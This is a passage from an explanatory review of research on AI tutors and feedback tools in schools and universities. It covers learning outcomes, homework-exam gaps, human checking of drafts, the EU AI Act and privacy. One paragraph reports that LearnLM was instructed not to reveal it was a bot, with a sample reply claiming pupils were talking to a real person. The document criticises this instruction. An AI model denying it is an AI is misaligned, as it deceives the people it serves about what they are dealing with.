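Before the midterm exam, a randomly chosen third of the students received three emails encouraging them to try the assistant. The share who used it rose by 11 percentage points, but their grades barely changed (0.05 SD). Before the final exam, Gallegos sent a new random selection of about half the students three emails on how to learn with the assistant. The emails recommended working step by step, supplied prompts for producing practice questions and getting feedback, and told students to verify the answers. Students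 who received them scored 0.22 SD higher on the final, and the pass rate rose from 65% to about 77%. The business students' exam had a written part and a multiple-choice part, and their scores detectably improved only on the written part.

Three emails cost almost nothing, so this is an impressive result. But the trial doesn't show that guidance works better than encouragement. The 95% confidence intervals, about −0.17 to 0.28 SD for encouragement and 0.02 to 0.41 SD for guidance, overlap so much that the true effects could be the same. Students may also have worked harder for the final, which decided whether they passed the course.

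The guidance emails also increased use of the assistant by 11 percentage points, as much as the encouragement had. Answering practice questions would be good advice even without AI. Gallegos acknowledges that the emails may have changed how students studied in general, so the result measures the effect of the whole package of advice.

### Waiting until students know the basics

Another proposal is to keep AI away from students until they know the basics, as Li suggested after the experiment with the faulty statistics chatbot. There is little direct evidence on whether this works, and several trials count against the simplest version of it. Teachers in the Turkish trial had already taught each topic, and pupils still learned less with ordinary ChatGPT. Most people in Liu and colleagues' second experiment could already do easy fractions before they got the AI. Contractor and Reyes's students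 knew little about their topics but gained from using AI, although students with better academic records tended to gain more.

Asking students to try each problem before they get help may matter more than making them wait weeks for it. Contractor and Reyes mention a mathematics platform, studied by Kim and colleagues (2025), that offers AI tutoring only after an attempt. Attempting a problem first makes students practice retrieving what they know, and an instant answer removes that practice. This rule is easy to build into a homework platform.

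### The gap between homework and exam scores

Trials are short, so researchers have also looked for over-reliance in ordinary course records. *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (2025) defines two measures. One is the difference

Δ = average homework score − exam score

for each student. The other is the correlation between homework and exam scores within a course. Students who do well on homework normally do well in the exam too, so if the correlation disappears, homework no longer says much about what a student knows.

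Neither measure shows by itself that students have learned less. Suppose a class averages 75 on homework and 70 on the exam, so Δ is 5. Then students start using AI, and the homework average rises to 90 while the exam average stays at 70. Δ is now 20, but the students know as much as before. The correlation can also weaken just because nearly everyone gets close to full marks on homework.

Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, found signs that AI help with homework is raising grades. The study covers more than 500,000 grades in 319 courses at a Texas university from 2018 to 2025. After ChatGPT appeared, the share of A grades rose more in courses with a lot of writing and coding. The rise was 13 percentage points larger in a course made up entirely of such tasks than in a course with none. In an average course, they were 24% of the tasks, which implies a rise of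 about three points. The increase was concentrated in courses where homework counted for more of the grade. If students had just learned more, grades should have risen in courses that relied on exams too. However, Chirikov had no separate homework and exam scores, so the study can't show whether students learned less.

Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one Chinese county over 30 months, in nine subjects including physics, chemistry and biology. About 80% had started using AI by June 2025. Six to ten months after pupils started, their homework scores were 18% higher and they took 45 minutes over an assignment instead of 64. But their scores in monthly exams without AI were 20% lower, and about 22% lower in science and mathematics.

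Most of the loss was among pupils who finished their homework faster than even the quickest pupils without AI, which suggests that they were copying answers. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam scores to them. This doesn't prove that making pupils spend longer would help, because those who took their time may have had stricter parents or known better how to learn with AI.

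The pupils weren't randomly assigned, and they self-reported when they started using AI. A pupil losing interest in school might start using AI and stop studying in the same month. The researchers reply that future users and non-users had almost identical scores beforehand, and that only five pupils without AI ever had such a large drop. That makes a coincidence unlikely, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. It is 0.84 SD in mathematics, while the PISA gap in science between students who used AI for specific tasks and those who didn't was only about 0.2 SD. The pupils had also cut their total study time by only 5–6%. Copying homework plausibly lowers exam scores, but schools elsewhere shouldn't expect a loss this large.

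Rismanchian and colleagues compared two kinds of problems on ALEKS, an American mathematics platform. Students can paste the word problems into a chatbot, but they have to solve the graph problems by moving things on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% among high school students and didn't change detectably in grade 5. In a separate placement test, students also answered word problems faster than before, but only when nobody was supervising them.

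In supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students would previously have got a problem right, about 53% would now. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, which would raise the same 60% to about 74%. It is hard to explain these opposite changes by anything except AI.

Even so, the researchers never observed anyone using AI, and they measured study time in different students from those who took the placement tests. The supervised result is also imprecise, since the data are consistent with a drop in the odds of between 2% and 44%. Four of the five authors work for the company that owns ALEKS.

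Records from single courses differ on whether students who use AI more get lower scores. *Argus* (2026) describes software that rates programming homework for signs of AI use. In spring 2020, before ChatGPT, students whose homework had higher ratings did slightly better in exams (a correlation of 0.16). By spring 2026 they did much worse, with correlations of about −0.52 for the two midterms and −0.31 for the final. But *Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era* (2026) found no meaningful link between AI use and scores in a computing course that allowed AI and gave in-class written quizzes on the homework. Perhaps the quizzes gave students a reason to understand what they handed in. But the students reported their own AI use, and inaccurate reports could have hidden a link.

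As with the PISA results, the negative correlations might arise because struggling students use AI more. In a course on mathematical proof described in *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025), students with lower scores on an earlier exam used the AI tutor more often. Comparing each student's exam scores before and after they started using AI would help, but a lecturer would still need to know what students used it for.

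## Who checks the assistant

Students often miss a tutor's mistakes when a topic is new to them, and they can rely too heavily even on a tutor that makes none, so someone else has to do part of the checking. A person can approve each message before the student sees it, or read a sample of conversations afterwards. A school or university can test a product before adopting it, and governments can impose legal duties on the companies that make these products.

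Each check finds different problems. Suppose an AI tutor says that the collision in the clay problem conserves kinetic energy. Only someone who approves messages before they are sent can stop the student from seeing that mistake. Someone reading a sample of the messages might notice that half the class got the same wrong explanation. A trial might show that the tutor's users did worse in the exam, but not why. A law might require the company to measure and document the tutor's accuracy, but only if the law covers tutoring.

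### Approving every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, a December 2025 report by Google and the mathematics platform Eedi, describes a trial in which human tutors checked every message drafted by Google's LearnLM before pupils saw it. The trial involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. When pupils answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, some got a hint written in advance and others got a chat with a tutor. Each chat was randomly assigned either to a human tutor, who wrote the messages, or to LearnLM, whose drafts a human tutor approved, edited or replaced. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers.

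The tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4% counting those in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. They made 44.3% of their edits to adjust the pace of the conversation, because LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a pupil had found the answer and wanted to leave. Another 33.6% of edits made a message clearer or more accurate, and 19.5% changed its tone.

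Of the five LearnLM drafts with factual errors, one gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and another gave a pupil's answer as "Certain" when it was "Impossible". The second kind of mistake would be easy to miss without seeing the pupil's answer.

The table shows how often pupils then answered correctly, adjusted for their earlier performance.

| Support after a wrong answer | Same question, second try | First question on the next topic |
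|---|---|---|
| Hint written in advance | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The last column matters most because pupils answered that question without help. The advantage of 5.5 percentage points over human tutors is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4. The supervised AI was probably at least as good as a human tutor working alone, but the trial doesn't establish that it was better. Pupils also answered the question on the same day, so the trial can't show what they remembered later.

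### Why the trial doesn't clear an unsupervised tutor

Every pupil in the trial used LearnLM through a teacher, so the results are for a teacher and a model working together. The teacher changed about a quarter of what the model wrote. Without those changes, more pupils might have lost patience and left.

The error count is also a minimum, because after the trial tutors looked for errors among the drafts they had edited, not among the 2,691 they had approved. If 1% of the approved drafts contained an unnoticed mistake, there would have been about 27 more errors.

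The tutors found no harmful drafts, but rare problems can escape a trial of this size. If each draft had the same chance p of being harmful, the largest p that would still give a 5% chance of seeing none in 3,617 satisfies

(1 − p)³⁶¹⁷ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.0008, or about 1 in 1,200.

If about 0.08% of messages were harmful, a platform sending a million messages a week would send about 800 harmful ones. The true rate may be far lower, but this trial can't show that.

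LearnLM also had an easier task than a science tutor often has, because Eedi gave it the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind that answer. A student who photographs half a page of chemistry working provides none of these.

Checking every message is expensive. In a small simulation after the trial, six tutors ran chats while six others played pupils. Chats in which tutors supervised the AI took longer than chats without it (5.1 minutes against 3.9), but tutors could run an average of 3.5 at once instead of 2.3. The researchers estimated that this raised a tutor's capacity from about 35 chats an hour to 41 and cut the cost of a chat from £1.00 to £0.86. The AI model accounted for less than half a penny of the £0.86. A school could save nearly all of the cost by removing the tutor, but the trial did not test this.

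One of LearnLM's standing instructions was not to let pupils know that it was a bot, and a sample reply to rude pupils said that they were speaking to a real person. The researchers had told pupils that their tutors might use AI, but the screen looked the same whether or not they did. The instruction would be harder to defend without a human tutor, because the sample reply was roughly true while a tutor approved every message but would be a lie if the AI were unsupervised.

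### Checking comments on students' work

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea with written feedback, in a trial with 354 students and 11 human teaching assistants in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. Students drafted two essays and revised each one after receiving feedback. The teaching assistants wrote feedback as usual on one essay and used FeedbackWriter, a system built on GPT-4o, for the other. For each marking criterion in turn, FeedbackWriter highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the student had met the criterion and suggested a comment.

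The teaching assistants kept 88.7% of the AI's judgements and reversed the rest. With FeedbackWriter, they spent about as long on each essay as they did without it, but wrote more. First drafts of the second essay got about 15 comments instead of 7.5. Students' revisions were better by five percentage points, or 0.50 standard deviations.

But the students did not score detectably higher on a test the day after they handed in the revision. The better essays are therefore evidence of how well the students wrote with help, and they may simply have followed a longer list of comments. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* nevertheless says that AI used this way can "improve learning outcomes".

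The essay scores should also be treated with some caution. GPT-4o produced them by the same method that FeedbackWriter used to judge the drafts, so students who followed FeedbackWriter's suggestions may have been revising to suit the scoring method. The researchers randomly assigned 11 class sections rather than 354 individual students, although swapping the groups for the second essay helped even out differences between sections.

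The most useful lesson for a science course may be that marking criteria need to be more explicit for a model than for a person. The researchers had to rewrite many of their criteria because these relied on course knowledge that the human teaching assistants had and the model lacked. For example, "Perform a thorough welfare analysis" became an instruction to explain why a particular loss occurs and state that it is large. A physics teacher might similarly replace "uses energy correctly" with "applies conservation of energy only after the clay has stuck to the ball".

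### Whether the checker stays alert

A checker who stops reading and approves everything will agree with the AI 100% of the time, so high agreement doesn't prove that the AI is accurate.

The LearnLM simulation shows how hard reviewing drafts could become. At 41 chats an hour and about eight exchanges per chat, a tutor would review about 330 drafts an hour, or one every 11 seconds. If five in 3,617 contained a factual error, the tutor would see one about every two hours. People are not good at watching for errors that rare.

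Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's suggestions too much. Prothero (2025) reports in *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* that Common Sense Media warned of it after testing four AI assistants for teachers. The organisation was especially concerned about new teachers, who may lack the experience to recognise a poor suggestion.

The Michigan records are somewhat reassuring. On the first essay, the teaching assistants reversed 4.7 judgements per first draft and 4.4 per revision, so they were still disagreeing in the second round. On the second essay the figure was below one. The researchers think the criteria for that essay were clearer. That seems a better explanation than fading attention, because the groups had swapped and the people using FeedbackWriter for the second essay were new to it.

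When an independent expert marked 60 essays, GPT-4o's judgements matched the expert's 84.6% of the time, compared with 88.7% for the teaching assistants, who could see GPT-4o's judgements as they worked. The teaching assistants may have let some mistakes through, but the expert may also have been stricter, or the 60 essays harder to mark.

Lu and colleagues designed FeedbackWriter to make careless approval less likely. The comment boxes started empty, so a teaching assistant had to choose a suggestion before a student could receive it. The highlighted sentences made the AI's judgement quick to check. The teaching assistants said they formed their own view first, and they preferred an AI that was too strict to one that was too lenient. One said, "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something."

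These were strong students who had trained for a semester and knew that researchers were recording their work. A tired teacher with 150 reports to mark might behave differently. Researchers could test this directly by planting errors in the drafts and counting how many the checker catches, as they did with students in the statistics experiment. Neither the LearnLM trial nor the Michigan trial did this.

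### When teachers use AI to prepare lessons

Teachers who use AI to write worksheets have to check the results themselves, usually unsupervised. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth tested how teachers' use of AI affects their students. Their ten-week trial in spring 2025 included 193 teachers and 2,816 students at 14 middle and high schools in a private chain in Turkey, and covered several subjects, not just science. The researchers randomly assigned whole subject departments because colleagues in a department often share materials.

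Some departments got an hour of training and an assistant that ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials from Turkey's national curriculum. The others taught as usual. Students whose teachers had the assistant found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their motivation was 0.11 standard deviations lower, which would put the average student at about the 46th percentile of the comparison group. Exam scores did not change detectably on average.

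Among students of weaker teachers, however, exam scores were about 0.13 SD lower. The researchers identified these teachers by comparing their classes' performance before the trial with that of other classes in the same department. Kirschner adds in *Efficient ≠ Good* that these students' confidence fell by 0.18 SD, while students of stronger teachers showed no reliable harm.

*Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) reports Sungu's explanation that stronger teachers may treat what the AI writes as a first draft and adapt it, while weaker ones may hand it out as it is. The records partly fit this explanation. According to *The Classroom AI Reality Check*, teachers used 66% of conversations to produce materials and only 16% to get help with teaching itself, such as correcting misconceptions. The median conversation contained just two requests from the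 teacher.

But a teacher who sends two requests may then spend an hour rewriting the worksheet. The researchers did not examine the materials, watch the lessons, or measure motivation before the trial. Many exam scores were also bunched near the top. Teachers without the assistant could use other AI tools, so the trial compares this particular assistant with whatever teachers would otherwise have done.

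The results still count against relying on teachers' judgement as the only safeguard. If Sungu is right, checking fails most often where the teaching is already weakest. A school could have departments review AI-written materials together before anyone uses them, though this would take up some of the time the AI saved.

### Reading a sample afterwards

Some problems become visible only when testers compare many replies. Common Sense Media asked assistants made by Google and MagicSchool for ways to handle a disruptive student, changing only the student's name. Prothero reports that "Annie" tended to get suggestions for calming the situation, "Lakeesha" tended to get immediate responses, and "Kareem" got little specific guidance. Each reply looked reasonable by itself. Google switched off a shortcut to this feature while it looked into the findings, and MagicSchool said it could not reproduce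 them.

A lecturer can look for patterns in a course assistant's conversations too, then correct the source material and tell the whole class.

The rarer a problem is, the more messages a reviewer has to read to find it. If 1% of messages contain an error, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. If the error rate is 0.1%, even a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance. The reviewer may still miss an error that is in the sample.

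A lecturer might need a few hours to read 300 messages with enough context to judge them. Longer work takes much more time. The expert in the Michigan trial needed over 13 hours for 60 essays. The sample should include messages that somebody has already approved, which the LearnLM error review left out. Otherwise it will mostly contain mistakes that people have already caught.

The main weakness of having a lecturer sample conversations is delay. By the time the lecturer finds an error, students may have used the wrong explanation in homework or an exam. The lecturer also can't sample conversations that students have with a general chatbot on their own accounts, where much of the use happens.

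### Testing a product before adopting it

Students may learn nothing from an assistant even if every message it sends is accurate, and only a test of their learning can show whether they did. In *AI, AI Everywhere, and Not a Chance to Think*, Clark, Engelberg and colleagues (2026) describe how the University of Maryland decided to test its assistant before releasing it widely. Releasing it to every class would have left no similar classes without it for comparison.

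In the trial, grades were lower in classes with the assistant. The trial did not settle whether the assistant caused this, but the result gave the university a reason to wait. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* says that giving students access to a tool "is not, by itself, an instructional intervention". Instructors may still use the assistant, but the university tells them to treat it as a supplement to course materials, problem-solving and office hours. The advice is sensible, but the trial did not test whether following it improves results.

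A trial like this takes at least a term, plus months of planning and analysis, and the product may change in that time. Harrison and colleagues, who ran the Medly trial in English schools, call this intervention drift. A company can replace the underlying model, rewrite the feedback or add lessons, and schools can change how they use the product, such as by moving it from homework into class. The trial's result can then be correct for a version that no longer exists.

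The tutor in the LearnLM trial was built from Gemini 2.0 Flash. By the time the report came out, Google was telling anyone who wanted to repeat the work to use Gemini 2.5 Pro instead. The newer model might well be better at mathematics, but nobody had tested whether it kept asking questions after pupils had lost patience.

Harrison and colleagues propose running repeated short randomised trials. Teachers run each trial over a few weeks with their own classes, while a shared online platform assigns pupils at random and analyses the scores. The first trial gives an early sign of whether the product works, and later ones test whether the result holds for other pupils, topics and versions. Each trial has to record which version pupils used and how they used it, so researchers can see whether a change in results followed a change in the product.

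Repeating a trial makes the estimate more precise if the effect stays the same. The 95% interval for Medly ran from 0.18 to 0.48 SD, a width of 0.30. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so combining four trials of the same size would halve it to 0.15. If changes to the product also change its effect, the combined average may not describe any version. The researchers suggest that a product's teaching methods, such as how it gives hints, may change less than its software, so evidence about the methods could stay useful for longer.

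Repeating a trial doesn't remove a flaw that every trial shares. If pupils who struggle with the AI keep dropping out, or if the test always resembles the practice questions, ten trials will produce a precise but wrong estimate. Four-week trials also can't show what a year of use does to pupils' ability to work alone. All five researchers are affiliated with What Worked Education, which has an interest in the proposal because its WhatWorked Teachers platform ran the Medly trial.

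Even so, this seems a better plan than waiting for one large trial of a product that may have changed by the time the results arrive. Between trials, a school could keep a set of typical student mistakes and test the tutor on them after each update. This would quickly show whether the new version had become worse at diagnosing mistakes, though it wouldn't measure learning.

### What European law covers

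The European Union's AI Act classifies a system mainly by what its maker intends it to do. Some uses in education count as high-risk, including deciding who gets into a school, evaluating what students have learned and monitoring students for cheating. High-risk systems are allowed, but their makers have to show that the systems work accurately, assess the risks and provide for human oversight.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) place most AI tutors outside the high-risk category. They distinguish formative assessment, which helps students improve while they are learning, from summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification.

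| Use of AI | Status in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| A tutor gives feedback and guidance on practice work | Not high-risk |
| Students choose to use a learning app that leads to no recognised certificate | Not high-risk |
| A system proposes grades for tests that count towards a final mark | High-risk |
| A learning assistant writes progress reports that teachers use to decide final grades | High-risk |
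| Software averages grades that teachers have already given | Exempt, because the task is narrow and procedural |

A system that comments on a student's first attempt at the clay problem would therefore not be high-risk. If it also proposed a mark that counted towards the final grade, it would be high-risk even if a teacher approved every mark, because the European Commission says that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose. FeedbackWriter would be hard to classify in Europe because its comments on first drafts were formative, but the teaching assistants also used its judgements to score the final essays.

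It isn't entirely clear whether tutors that decide what a student studies next count as high-risk. The draft lists steering students towards remedial or more advanced material as a possible purpose of an evaluation, but it also says that systems that adjust the difficulty of course materials to a student's performance should not count as high-risk. A tutor that kept a student on easy chemistry for a year could affect that student's future as much as a grade would.

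The Act also bans systems that infer students' emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. An AI tutor that scanned students' faces for boredom would presumably break this rule.

None of the high-risk duties for education apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The guidelines are not law, but Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, expects regulators to use them as a starting point. It also reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026.

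The Act's approach is reasonable if the main danger is an unfair grade or a rejected application. It offers much less protection against a tutor that explains physics badly. A tutor classed as low-risk under the Act can still teach a student something false, and the school remains responsible for finding out whether the tutor helps students learn.

### Student privacy

Someone has to read students' conversations with the assistant to check it, and those conversations can contain names, marks, worries and admissions of not having done the work. More thorough checking can therefore reduce students' privacy.

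Eedi's software sent LearnLM each pupil's first name, year group and predicted score along with the question. The score helped the model choose how simply to explain things. The name allowed a friendlier greeting, but a tutor doesn't need it to explain fractions. Common Sense Media advises teachers to ask whether a detail such as a student's name will improve the reply or bias it. Its own test with different names is a good reason to leave names out.

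At Michigan, the researchers removed identifying details from essays before sending them to OpenAI, under an arrangement that the company would not keep the data. Students could refuse to share their data with the researchers, but they couldn't opt out of FeedbackWriter itself, because it was part of the course. Even with names removed, students may identify themselves in what they write.

The Medly trial used anonymised pupil records and got consent from headteachers rather than from every family. The researchers point out that some kinds of families are less likely to return a consent form, so requiring one can make a trial less representative. That is a fair argument for a short trial of ordinary revision, but it would be weaker for a product that stored years of conversations.

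Schools and teachers can also bargain with suppliers. Education Week reports that Anthropic agreed to safeguards that a teachers' union had demanded for the Claude for Teachers product, and that it will allow school districts more privacy and safety protections in their contracts.
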